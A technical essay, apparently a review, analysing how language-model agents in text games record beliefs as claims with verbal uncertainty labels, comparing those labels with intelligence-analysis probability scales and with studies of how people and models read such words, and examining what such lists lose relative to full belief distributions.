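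An Agent-BRACE list contains open questions as well as claims. For example, "Whether the shelf contains any items is unknown" makno claim about the shelf that could be true or false. The belief model could turn it into a claim by writing "The shelf contains items: unknown", but it can't do the same with "The location of the cookbook is unknown" without naming a location. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires claims to be verifiable. These bullets don't meet that requirement, but they still help the policy model by showing what the agent has yet to find out.

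### An example from a pantry

Singh and colleagues print two consecutive lists from a cooking game. According to the game's text, the agent is carrying nothing and is in a pantry with an empty wooden shelf and a closed plain door to the south. The agent then opens the door. The new text describes the pantry, the opened door and the agent's empty hands, but not the shelf. The last column of the table applies the prompt's own definitions.

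| Content of the bullet | First list | Second list | What the definitions require |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is in the pantry | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed both times |
| There is a south exit through the plain door | possible | confirmed | confirmed both times |
| The shelf is in the pantry and is "currently empty as observed" | probable | probable | confirmed, then almost certain |
| Whether the shelf contains any items | unknown | unknown | no such bullet, because the shelf is empty |
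| The agent is carrying nothing | confirmed | confirmed | confirmed both times |
| The location of the cookbook | unknown | unknown | unknown both times |
| Whether the recipe is accessible from here | unknown | no bullet | unknown both times |
| The plain door is open | no bullet | confirmed | confirmed in the second list |

The first list describes the shelf as empty in one bullet and its contents as unknown in the next. It also labels the shelf "probable" although the agent has just seen it. Singh and colleagues present the example as a success and cite the shelf's contents as something the model rightly left unknown, but the game's text had already shown whether the shelf was empty. The model repeats both bullets in the second list, when it no longer has the text that described the shelf, so it can't determine which bullet is right unless the agent looks again.

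The shelf bullet also combines two claims under one label. If "probable" applies only to the shelf's location, the claim that the shelf is empty has no label.

The bullet about the south exit shows a risk of working labels into sentences. In "The south exit is possible", "possible" could be a label for whether the exit exists or could mean that the agent can go that way. The model also uses the word inconsistently. After the agent opens the pantry door, the exit becomes "confirmed", but after it opens a patio door in another game, the exit stays "possible". Neither pantry list includes where the south exit leads, although the prompt requires it.

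Some of the wording would also become false if the agent moved. The second list includes a bullet saying that the agent has not observed the cookbook "here", meaning the pantry. If the belief model copied that bullet after the agent walked south, "here" would mean a room the agent had just entered. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* also requires that a claim make sense without its context, and naming the pantry would have met that requirement.

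None of these mistakes affected the agent's next move. It opened the door and went south, which was sensible because the cookbook wasn't in the room. In a game where the missing object might be on a shelf, the same list could lead the agent to search a shelf it had already seen was empty.

### Checking the list

These errors are easy to find because each claim has its own bullet, which a person can compare with the observation and correct without rewriting the others. In a generated game, the bullets can also be compared with the true state. TextWorld stores that state as small facts such as in(apple, fridge) and at(fridge, kitchen), so "The apple is in the fridge" has an exact counterpart. Singh and colleagues use another language model to make the comparison because the bullets are free text. An agent working outside a game has no record of the true state.

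Separate entries don't have to agree with one another, however. Even atomic claims can exclude each other, as "The chest is open" and "The chest is closed" do. TextWorld prevents this in its own record with a rule for each action. Leaving out the conditions about where the player and the container are, the rule for opening a container C is

closed(C) ⊸ open(C)

The arrow means that the game replaces the fact on the left with the one on the right, so it can't store both. A belief model only writes text, so it can add the new bullet without removing the old one.

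Luo and colleagues give the example of an agent that has recorded a microwave as both open and closed, and so can't tell whether to open it before putting a mug inside. Their system, PoS, adds a check. After the agent drafts an update, a second call to the same model looks for entries that conflict with each other or with the evidence, and the agent revises the draft before storing it. They measured the effect on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, by removing the check:

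| Model | Tasks completed with the check | Tasks completed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 88.8% | 73.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 94.0% | 91.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 97.0% | 94.8% |

The check mattered far more for Qwen3.7-Plus than for the two models that already did well. On a set of medical diagnosis cases, removing it lowered scores by less than one percentage point for each of the three models. Luo and colleagues think conflicts are more common when an agent must track things that change. The check also uses many tokens. On a third test, on software failure diagnosis, removing it from the Qwen3.7-Plus agent reduced total token use by 36% and lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 31.1%.

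A list can also be consistent and wrong. Choi and colleagues studied text memories that an agent rewrites at every step. In the one game they analysed claim by claim, false claims survived after the agent received observations that should have corrected them. Agreement between successive versions of a memory is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true, because the model may have copied the claim.

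Agent-BRACE's labels could make a false claim look well supported. Suppose the belief model wrongly records that the agent saw a key in the kitchen. At the next step, the claim fits the definition of "almost certain" because it appears in the list as an earlier observation that nothing has contradicted. It can keep that label until the agent returns to the kitchen. Discarding old claims more readily would remove some of these errors, but Choi and colleagues point out that it would also remove true facts the agent still needs.

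## What the uncertainty words mean to people and to models

Singh and colleagues attribute their seven labels to Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), an essay by a senior CIA analyst on how to express likelihood in intelligence reports. But Kent's own scale has five steps, each with a number, and it leaves out "possible" on purpose.

### Kent's scale

The essay traces the scale to a misunderstanding. In March 1951, a US intelligence report described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility", and a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

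Kent and a colleague first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to them. They soon decided that the differences were too fine for the evidence to support and for readers to notice, so they started again from the numbers:

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
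| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

Kent accepted some synonyms, such as "likely" for "probable", and "unlikely" or "doubtful" for "probably not". He also warned against using two expressions of uncertainty for the same claim. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, "we believe it likely" should mean only 56%, which is almost never what the writer intends. Agent-BRACE avoids this problem by allowing one label per bullet.

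Kent assigned no odds to "possible." He reserved it for important events that are neither certain nor impossible and whose likelihood the analyst cannot estimate more closely. It therefore covers everything between 0% and 100%, and Kent's first rule was that writers must never modify it. "Serious possibility" breaks this rule because "serious" implies high odds. Kent knew that people also use "possible" in everyday speech for a low probability, somewhere below 40%, 30% or 20%.

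### Likelihood and confidence

A note that the CIA later added to Kent's essay concedes that his efforts to put numbers on such judgments "did not prevail". US agencies have since adopted a numerical scale all the same. It appears in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive also known as ICD 203, from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts may use either set of terms:

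| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive also separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the basis for the judgment, including the amount and quality of source material. Analysts must not put a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. Suppose two agents in a text game each give a 50% chance that a chest is locked. One has tried a hundred chests in this game and found half of them locked, and the other has never seen a chest. They give the same likelihood, but the first agent has a much better basis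 for it.

The next table compares these scales with Agent-BRACE's labels. The second column shows the probabilities Singh and colleagues use to score the labels, though they list only five of the seven. The last column comes from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which merged earlier studies of how people translate 115 phrases into numbers.

| Agent-BRACE label | Singh and colleagues | Kent | ICD 203 | People's average |
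|---|---|---|---|---|
| confirmed | 100% | no entry | no entry | no entry |
| almost certain | not listed | 87–99% | 95–99% | 92% |
| probable | 75% | 63–87% | 55–80% | 68% |
| possible | 50% | no odds | no entry | 46% |
| unlikely | not listed | 20–40% | 20–45% | 20% |
| doubtful | 25% | 20–40% | no entry | 25% |
| unknown | 0% | no entry | no entry | 43% ("don't know") |

The scales agree fairly well on "almost certain" and "probable", the only two labels that are also headings on Kent's chart. Agent-BRACE ranks "unlikely" above "doubtful", but Kent treats them as synonyms, and people on average read "doubtful" as slightly more likely than "unlikely". The scales disagree most on "unknown".

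Agent-BRACE's labels look more like another system Kent describes, a code military attachés used to grade reports. Its grades ran from 1 to 6: confirmed by other sources, probably true, possibly true, doubtful, probably false, and cannot be judged. Kent complained that "possibly true" sat in the middle of the scale as if it had odds, and Agent-BRACE uses "possible" in the same way. The code also ends with a grade for missing information. Grade 6 means only that the reader has no basis for judging a report, not that the report is less likely to be true than one with grade 5. Reading "unknown" as the lowest probability on the scale confuses missing information with low probability.

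### How far people disagree

Averages hide how much individual readers differ. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion to Kent's essay, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of people answered within 10 percentage points of the most common answer. The analysts' answers included these:

| Expression | Most common answer | Share within 10 points |
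|---|---|---|
| almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| probably | 75% | 90% |
| unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| possibly | 50% | 53% |
| serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

Most of the answers for "possibly" fell between 10% and 80%. Some of the answers recorded as 50% were originally ranges, for which Wark entered the midpoint. Someone who agreed with Kent that "possible" covers everything from 10% to 90% was therefore recorded as answering 50%.

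Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz later combined 20 studies of 52 expressions. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that the combined studies showed broad agreement on most words but a split over "possible", which some people read as close to 0% and others as close to 50%. The average was about 37%, which describes neither group. For example, if about 70% of people meant 50% and the rest meant 5%, the average would be about 37%.

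People assign a wide range of probabilities even to familiar words. Collins, in *How likely is "likely"?*, describes a survey in which the middle 90% of answers ran from 55% to 90% for "likely" and from 20% to 80% for "real possibility". A writer and a reader can therefore differ by 35 percentage points on what "likely" means, even when both use the word normally.

Some of these words may set a minimum probability instead of standing for a single number. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people watched animations of a player searching boxes for hidden keys, then rated sentences about what the player believed. Its model fitted the ratings using a threshold for each word. The player thinks a key "might" be in a box if the player gives that box at least a 20% chance, and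 thinks it "likely" at 70% or more. On this account, "might" is also true of a box with a 90% chance, although a speaker would usually choose a stronger word.

The probabilities people assign to opposite words also don't always add up to 100%. In Mosteller and Youtz's figures, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%. A belief model can therefore change the probability by moving a negation from the label into the claim. With the averages from Duan and colleagues, "The key is in the kitchen: unlikely" means a 20% chance that the key is there, while "The key is not in the kitchen: likely" means about 34%, because people read "likely" as 66%. The change is much smaller at the extremes, since "impossible" and "certain" add up to 98%.

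### How models read the words

Petridis and colleagues tested eleven expressions on 19 language models, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model one expression at a time, without a surrounding sentence, and asked for a probability from 0 to 100. They repeated each question ten times.

On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do. They also agreed almost perfectly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words somewhat higher probabilities than people do, and their probabilities for opposite words added up to closer to 100% than people's did. For example, "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%.

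"Possible" again caused the most disagreement. The models' average was about 51%, compared with 37% for people. The higher figure isn't necessarily an error, because 51% is close to what one of the two groups of people means by the word. But if the belief model uses "possible" for a remote chance and the policy model treats it as an even chance, the policy model will give that possibility too much weight.

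Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent but made models disagree more with each other. However, several of the strongest models gave more varied answers about "possible". Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining the answer brings out different meanings of the word on different attempts. Explanations also introduced plain errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50%, and at least once it reversed the scale and answered 90%.

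The researchers then tested whether each model used words and numbers consistently in both directions:

1. They gave the model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described that probability.
2. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number.
3. They measured the difference between the two numbers.

They ran this round trip 150 times per model. A model that always answered 50 would have an average error of 25 points.

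| Model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 26.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Some error is unavoidable because a model uses a limited number of phrases. If k phrases divide the scale evenly, each covers 100/k points. A number in that range is on average a quarter of the range's width from the middle, so the smallest possible average error is 25/k points. Seven evenly spaced labels would give an error of about 3.6 points. GPT-5.5 produced 15 different numbers, which would allow an error as low as 1.7 points, so more than half of its 4.5-point error came from inconsistency.

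The small models' results are a reason for caution about Agent-BRACE, whose two versions use models with three and four billion parameters. The evidence is only indirect, because Singh and colleagues train their models on the seven labels, and the policy model has to choose suitable actions when it reads "probable" or "unlikely", not turn the labels into numbers. But a developer who put a model of this size in the same role without that training could not assume that it used the words consistently.

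### Reading a word and using it

Duan and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this one. They asked GPT-4o and other models to include uncertainty phrases in their answers to questions, then fitted the number for each phrase that best predicted which answers were correct. On a set of science questions, the fitted number for GPT-4o's "very likely" was 0.355, while people read the phrase as 0.853. For "almost certain", the fitted number was 0.677, compared with 0.92 for people.

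Petridis and colleagues studied what an uncertainty word means, while Duan and colleagues measured how often answers containing the word were right. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which did fairly well on the round trip. A weather forecaster can likewise know that "very likely" means about 85% and still use it for storms that arrive only a third of the time. In Agent-BRACE, the policy model has to interpret the labels and the belief model has to apply them correctly, so good results on one task don't guarantee good results on the other.

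The exact figures from Duan and colleagues also need caution. "Absolutely certain" received exactly 1 and "likely" exactly 0, which taken literally would mean that every answer containing "likely" was wrong. Three unrelated phrases, including "very likely", share the value 0.355. The numbers therefore look more like relative scores than frequencies. The method also averages the values of phrases that appear in the same answer, so a phrase's number can depend on the phrases around it.

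### How a model's own opinion changes its reading

Petridis and colleagues tested words in isolation, but an agent always reads a label together with a claim. Catarina Belem and colleagues studied this case and, according to Petridis and colleagues, found that models translate uncertainty words into probabilities much as people do, but give the same word a higher probability when they believe the statement it accompanies. People do this too, but much less.

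The task was to report how sure a speaker was, so the model's own estimate of the statement's probability should not have affected its answer. An agent that made the same mistake would count evidence twice. Suppose the belief model labels "The cookbook is in the kitchen" as "doubtful" because the agent has searched most of the kitchen. That label already reflects the fact that cookbooks are usually in kitchens. If the policy model raises the probability again for that reason, it undoes part of the update from the search.

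In an extreme case, the effect could be large. Suppose "doubtful" means 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and the policy model would give the kitchen 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, without the label. If it treated the label as independent evidence, it would multiply the odds and get 4 to 3, or 57%. The agent would then keep searching a kitchen that is labeled doubtful in its memory. No one has measured whether Agent-BRACE's policy model does this. The risk should be greatest in games that place objects in unusual rooms, where the model's own estimate is wrong and only the label can correct it.

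### Three things a label can express

The studies above all treat an uncertainty word as a probability. Agent-BRACE's labels mostly stand for a kind of evidence (seen this turn, seen earlier or inferred), and "unknown" stands for the absence of any. These meanings often go together, because people are usually surer of what they can see than of what they infer. They can also come apart:

| Situation | Probability of the claim | Closest label in the prompt |
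|---|---|---|
| The agent sees that the chest is open | 100% | confirmed |
| The agent saw a lamp in the hall ten steps ago, and another character has a 5% chance of removing it at each step | 60% | almost certain |
| The key must be in one of four rooms, and the agent has thoroughly searched the other three | 100% | probable |
| The agent has no information about whether the cellar has a window | no obvious figure | unknown |

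The lamp gets a stronger label than the key, although the key's location is certain and the lamp has a 40% chance of being gone. The label "almost certain" stays the same as time passes, but the prediction step of a proper update would lower the probability that the lamp is still there every turn.

Labels for kinds of evidence are still useful because they show whether a claim rests on an old observation that the agent might want to check again. But they mislead a reader who takes them for probabilities. Kent found the same confusion among analysts of aerial photographs, who called a building's function "possible" if it was more likely than the other functions they had considered. Kent would have called such a function "probable", and the analysts' "probable" matched his "almost certain".

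ICD 203 avoids this ambiguity by having analysts state likelihood and confidence separately. A belief statement could do the same with two short labels, as in "The lamp is in the hall: likely; last seen ten steps ago". This would lengthen the list, but it would make clear to the policy model whether a label refers to likelihood or confidence.

### What "unknown" should mean

Agent-BRACE ranks "unknown" below "doubtful", and Singh and colleagues score it as a probability of about 0. This can't be right. If the agent has no evidence about whether a chest is locked, "the chest is locked" and "the chest is unlocked" both deserve "unknown", but they can't both have a probability of about 0, because one of them must be true. "Doubtful" doesn't have this problem, since evidence against "locked" is evidence for "unlocked".

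The difference affects what an agent should do. Suppose that finding a key earns a reward of 10 and searching the cellar carries a penalty of 1. If the probability that the key is there is 25%, the search is worth 1.5 on average. If "unknown" means 0%, the search is worth −1, and the agent has no reason to search a place it has no information about. The policy model receives the word, not the number, so it may well treat "unknown" as a reason to explore. But scoring "unknown" as 0 does distort the Brier score. If claims with this label are true with frequency q, scoring them as 0 gives an average Brier score of q, while scoring them as 0.5 gives 0.25 (lower is better). Zero is therefore the better choice only if fewer than a quarter of the claims are true, and in Singh and colleagues' measurements more than half were.

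An even chance seems more natural and is close to the 43% that people give "don't know", but it works only when there are two alternatives, such as "locked" and "unlocked". If a key is in one of four rooms and the agent labels each room "unknown", four probabilities of 50% add up to 200%. Dividing the probability equally gives each room 25%, but then the number for "unknown" depends on how many rooms the agent lists. If the agent discovers that the pantry is a separate fifth room, each figure drops to 20%, even though the agent has learned nothing about the key.

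Ying and colleagues avoid the difficulty by applying uncertainty to a question instead of a claim. In their model, a player is uncertain where a key is if the player gives no box at least a 70% chance of holding it. This definition fits Agent-BRACE bullets such as "The location of the cookbook is unknown". But it is vague, because it covers both an agent with no idea where the cookbook is and an agent that sees a 60% chance that it is in the kitchen.

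An agent that knows a chance is even should also respond to evidence differently from one that doesn't know the chance. If an agent knows that a coin is fair and sees three heads in a row, it should still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Suppose instead that a machine produces heads at some fixed rate, and the agent considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. The agent should also start with a 50% chance of heads, but after three heads in a row it should give the next toss an 80% chance of heads. A full belief distribution over the machine's possible rates captures this difference, while a single probability or label for the next toss doesn't.

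Imprecise probability represents such cases with a range instead of a single number. Complete ignorance is the interval from 0 to 1. If a claim has an interval from a to b, its negation has one from 1 − b to 1 − a, so a claim and its negation can both have the interval from 0 to 1. The same interval works for any number of rooms. Kent's "possible" covers this interval except for the two endpoints. He would therefore have used "possible" where Agent-BRACE uses "unknown", while Agent-BRACE's "possible" corresponds to his "chances about even". Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, propose prompts that ask language models for imprecise probabilities, and argue that methods built on ordinary probability fail in some settings, including ambiguous questions.

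Intervals have a cost of their own, which a variant of the Tiger problem shows. Suppose the agent doesn't know how the tiger's door was chosen, so it has no reason to start from 50%. It can update an interval by applying Bayes' rule to every probability inside it. The table shows the probability that the tiger is on the left after reports that are each 85% accurate:

| Reports of "left" | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.1 to 0.9 | Starting from 0 to 1 |
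|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.39 to 0.98 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.78 to 0.997 | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.95 to 0.999 | 0 to 1 |

Opening the right-hand door breaks even at a probability of about 0.91. A cautious agent opens it only if every probability in its interval is above that figure. It does so after two reports if it starts from an even chance, and after three if it starts from the interval 0.1 to 0.9. If it starts from the interval 0 to 1, it listens forever, because no number of reports can move a probability away from exactly 0 or 1.

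"Unknown" therefore works best outside the graded scale, as a sign that the agent has no estimate yet. The belief model should replace it with a graded label as soon as there is any evidence. A language model will often have some from the start, because its training covers general facts, such as that cookbooks are usually in kitchens and that cellars seldom have large windows.

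## How much of a belief distribution a list of labelled claims preserves

A list of labelled claims contains less information than a belief distribution, even if every label stands for an exact and correct probability. Each label gives only a marginal probability, the probability of one claim by itself, while a belief distribution also gives the joint probabilities of combinations of claims. Ten yes-or-no claims have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so specifying a distribution over them takes 1,023 numbers (the last follows because they add up to 1), compared with ten for the list. Replacing those ten numbers with words also loses precision.

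### What separate probabilities leave open

Suppose an agent can explore a cellar only if its lamp works and the cellar door is unlocked, and each of these claims has a probability of 0.75. If two claims A and B have probabilities p and q, the probability that both are true lies within these limits:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(p, q)

The upper limit holds because a combination can't be more likely than either of its parts. The lower limit holds because the probability of "A or B" equals p + q − P(A and B), which can't exceed 1. For the cellar, the probability that both claims are true is between 0.50 and 0.75, and about 0.56 if they are independent. If making the trip reduces the reward by 6 and exploring the cellar adds 10, the expected net reward is between −1 and +1.5, so the agent can't tell from the two probabilities whether to go.

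The limits are closer together when both claims are nearly certain. Two claims labelled "almost certain", at 0.95 each, have a joint probability between 0.90 and 0.95. But if a plan depends on ten such claims, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

### Three rooms and a key

Suppose an agent's list has one bullet each for a key in the kitchen, the pantry and the cellar. All three have the label "possible", which stands for 1/3 in this example. At least three different distributions fit this list:

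| | Exactly one room has a key | The rooms are independent | Every room has a key, or none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in any given room, at the start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| At least one key in the house | 1 | 19/27 | 1/3 |
| Key in the cellar, after an empty kitchen | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Key in the cellar, after an empty kitchen and pantry | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

Suppose a list gives each of three rooms a 1/3 chance of containing a key but doesn't record how the three claims are related. If there is exactly one key and the first two rooms are empty, the key must be in the third room, the cellar. If the claims are independent, the cellar still has a 1/3 chance after two empty rooms, and the chance that the house never had a key is (2/3)³ = 8/27. Suppose also that finding a key adds 10 to the agent's score and entering the cellar subtracts 4. After two empty rooms, entering the cellar changes the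 expected score by +6 if there is exactly one key, by about −0.7 if the claims are independent, and by −4 if they are related so that two empty rooms mean the third is empty too.

Adding the bullet "Exactly one room holds the key: confirmed" restores the whole distribution, because only three of the eight combinations remain and the labels give the probability of each. Without this bullet, a language model can often still infer from the phrase "the brass key" that there is a single key, which can't be in two rooms at once. But the phrase doesn't imply that the key is in one of the three rooms.

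The label on the extra bullet also matters. Under Agent-BRACE's definitions, a claim inferred from the goal is only "probable". Suppose "probable" means a 75% chance that one of the three rooms has the key, divided equally among them. Each room then starts at 1/4. If the agent searches the other two rooms and finds no key, the cellar's probability rises only to 1/2, because the key is equally likely to be in none of the three rooms.

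*Belief Memory* stores rival conclusions about the same question as separate entries, each with its own probability. It groups them by question, so a model reading them can see that they are alternatives, but it doesn't make their probabilities add up to 1. An observation that supports a conclusion with strength Δ raises its probability from p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ). If an observation supports a rival, the system cuts the conclusion's probability to 0.25. Neither rule raises a conclusion's probability when its rivals are ruled out, so finding two rooms empty would not raise the cellar's probability unless the system treated those observations as support for the cellar.

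A list can need many more claims to describe the links between objects than to describe where each object is. If ten objects are each in one of eight rooms, the list needs 80 claims about locations and ten claims that an object is in exactly one room. These 90 claims describe each object's location but not the links between objects, such as the possibility that a thief took the lamp and the rope together. Fully describing the link between two objects takes another 49 numbers, and ten objects form 45 pairs, so describing all the pairs takes 2,205 more numbers. A full distribution also includes links among three or more objects, which brings the total to 8¹⁰ − 1 numbers, more than a billion.

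Most of these links don't exist in any particular game, so a list needs bullets only for those that do, but new links keep forming.

### Beliefs kept in separate parts

This problem predates language-model agents. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (1998) give an example in which all the variables start out independent and few affect each other directly, but every variable depends on every other by the third time step. If the example includes an observation, this takes only two steps.

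Boyen and Koller's solution is to drop most of the links between variables. They divide the variables into groups and keep a full distribution for each group. To get the probability of a complete state, they multiply the groups' probabilities as if the groups were independent. After each update, they discard any links that have formed between groups. A list of single claims with numerical probabilities would be the extreme version, with one variable in each group.

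Discarding links introduces some error at every step. Boyen and Koller measure it by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of a state and the approximate one. They prove that random change in the environment shrinks the error left over from earlier steps. If each approximation adds at most ε, the expected total is at most

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … ≤ ε/γ

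Here γ is the mixing rate, which measures how quickly the environment's starting state stops affecting its later states. It is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two starting states. If another character has a 5% chance of moving a lamp between two rooms at each step, γ is 0.1 and the total error stays below 10ε.

If a hidden fact never changes, γ is 0 and the formula gives no limit. This is usual in a text game, where a key stays in its drawer until the agent moves it, and it is also true of the Tiger problem while the agent listens. When the agent opens a door, however, the next tiger's position is random, so γ is 1 and any earlier error disappears.

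In experiments, the choice of groups made a large difference. One test used a model of freeway traffic with ten variables that fall naturally into two groups of five:

| Division of the ten variables | Average error |
|---|---|
| The two natural groups of five | 0.0006 |
| The same groups, each split again (3, 2, 4 and 1) | 0.015 |
| Groups of 3, 3 and 4 that ignore the model's structure | 0.13 |

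The two natural groups made the calculation 15 times faster than an exact one. The actual error stayed small throughout, even though the guarantee was very weak. For these groups, Boyen and Koller could show only that γ was at least 4 × 10⁻⁸, which allows a total error 25 million times the error from one step.

In a second test, on a model of a water purification plant, letting the groups share variables cut the average error from 0.006 to 0.0015. A labelled list could do the equivalent by keeping strongly linked facts in one claim, such as "The lamp and the rope are in the same room: probable", and letting claims overlap.

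A labelled list would do worse than these results, because Boyen and Koller's program had an exact model of how the environment changes and stored each group's probabilities at full precision. A belief model has to estimate how the environment changes, and its labels can record probabilities only approximately.

### Two different situations with the same label

Coarse labels can also hide a difference that matters for a single claim. Take the Tiger problem (10 for the reward door, −100 for the tiger's door, −1 for listening), but suppose that listening is right only 70% of the time. The table uses ICD 203's ranges for the labels:

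| Lead of "left" in reports | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Label | Expected value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | likely | −23.0 |
| 2 | 0.845 | very likely | −7.1 |
| 3 | 0.927 | very likely | +2.0 |
| 4 | 0.967 | almost certain | +6.4 |

The label "very likely" covers probabilities from 80% to 95%, which includes the break-even point of about 0.909. An agent with one action left should listen if its lead is two and open the door if its lead is three, but its list of claims is the same in both cases. If it always opens on "very likely", it loses 7.1 points instead of 1 when the lead is two. If it treats the label as its midpoint, 0.875, it never opens, and it scores about 3 points less than it could when the lead is three.

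Over an unlimited series of rounds, this confusion does little harm. The agent loses about 0.60 per action on average if it opens at a lead of three, but only about 0.28 if it opens at four or five, so it should wait for one of these. Both have the label "almost certain", and an agent that opens as soon as this label applies does about as well as it can, provided that it reaches the label.

### Updating from labels alone

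The belief model that Singh and colleagues trained can't look back at the history. If the list contains "The tiger is on the left: very likely" and nothing else about the tiger, the model can't tell whether the lead was two or three. One reasonable rule is to take the midpoint of the label's range, apply Bayes' rule, and choose the label for the result. With the 70% sensor, further reports of "left" have these effects:

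| Current label | Midpoint | After another "left" | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
| roughly even chance | 0.500 | 0.700 | likely |
| likely | 0.675 | 0.829 | very likely |
| very likely | 0.875 | 0.942 | very likely |

The last row repeats each time the agent hears "left" again. The report raises the probability from 0.875 to 0.942, but the label stays at "very likely", so the next update starts from 0.875 again. The agent never reaches "almost certain", however many times in a row it hears "left". Since 0.875 is below the break-even point, it would keep listening and lose 1 unit of reward each time.

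A contrary report does change the label. One report of "right" lowers 0.875 to 0.75, which is only "likely". The two directions differ because the midpoint's odds (7 to 1) are closer to the odds at the lower end of the range (4 to 1) than to those at the upper end (19 to 1). A report must multiply the odds by more than 19/7, or about 2.7, to raise the label, but dividing them by anything more than 7/4, or 1.75, lowers it. A 70% report changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, or about 2.3, so it can lower this label but not raise it. The same is true of reports from any sensor between about 64% and 73% accurate.

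The original 85% sensor is strong enough to avoid the trap, because one report takes the agent from 0.875 to 0.975. Smaller errors remain. A "left" report followed by a "right" report should cancel, for example, but the rule gives 0.553, which is labelled "likely". The errors are worst with weak clues. If each report is right 54% of the time, twenty more reports for one side than for the other make it 96% likely that the tiger is on that side, but an agent that starts at "roughly even chance" never leaves that label.

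A language model could follow a better rule. Seven labels can represent every lead from −3 to +3 if each agreeing report moves the label up one step. An agent that opens a door at a lead of three would then track its evidence exactly. But "almost certain" would mean a probability of 0.927, which is too low for that phrase under ICD 203, and the same mapping from labels to probabilities would be wrong for a sensor with a different accuracy.

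A simpler option is to add a claim about the evidence, such as "There have been three more reports of 'left' than of 'right'". Agent-BRACE's prompt forbids percentages but not counts, so its format allows this. In the Tiger problem, that one claim preserves the entire belief distribution because every report is equally reliable. If the evidence varies in strength, the agent has to list more of it, and the list begins to resemble the full history.

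Chattopadhayay and Halder consider any summary that an agent can update using only the summary, its action and the new observation. They prove that if the summary predicts the state and the next observation as well as the full history would, it must differ whenever the belief distribution differs. The lead in the Tiger problem can be any whole number, so no fixed set of claims and labels can meet this standard. But to act optimally with the 85% sensor, the agent only needs to distinguish five leads, from −2 to +2, because the best policy opens a door at a lead of two.

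### Beliefs that only rank the possibilities

Another option is to use only the order of the labels, without treating them as rounded probabilities. *A Possibilistic Model for Qualitative Sequential Decision Problems under Uncertainty* (Sabbadin, 1999) builds a complete version of the POMDP this way. Each state has a degree of possibility from a finite ordered scale that runs from "impossible" to "completely plausible", and at least one state must have the top degree. The degrees don't have to sum to a fixed total, and the updates replace multiplication with minimums and addition with maximums.

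The main advantage is that the number of possible beliefs is finite. With seven degrees and eight states there are at most 7⁸ (about 5.8 million) beliefs, and far fewer may come up in practice. In Sabbadin's example, a robot in a small room can sense only the walls around it, and just eight beliefs can arise. A program can work out the best action for each one in advance.

The method handles elimination well because it assigns a degree to each complete state rather than to each separate claim. If the key must be in the kitchen, the pantry or the cellar, and the agent rules out two of those rooms, the state with the key in the third room must have the top degree.

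It handles repeated evidence badly. Suppose that in the Tiger problem a correct report is completely plausible and a wrong one is only "slightly possible". Under Sabbadin's definition of conditioning, the agent's beliefs change as follows:

1. At the start, both sides are completely plausible.
2. After a report of "left", the right side drops to "slightly possible".
3. After a second "left", nothing changes, because the smaller of two equal degrees is the same degree.
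4. After a report of "right", the two sides are equal again, so both return to "completely plausible".

The agent can't distinguish one agreeing report from ten, so one contrary report cancels any number of them, and opening the door never looks safer than it did after the first. Sabbadin notes that researchers have not agreed on a single conditioning rule for this framework. The rule in the paper suits a purely ordinal scale.

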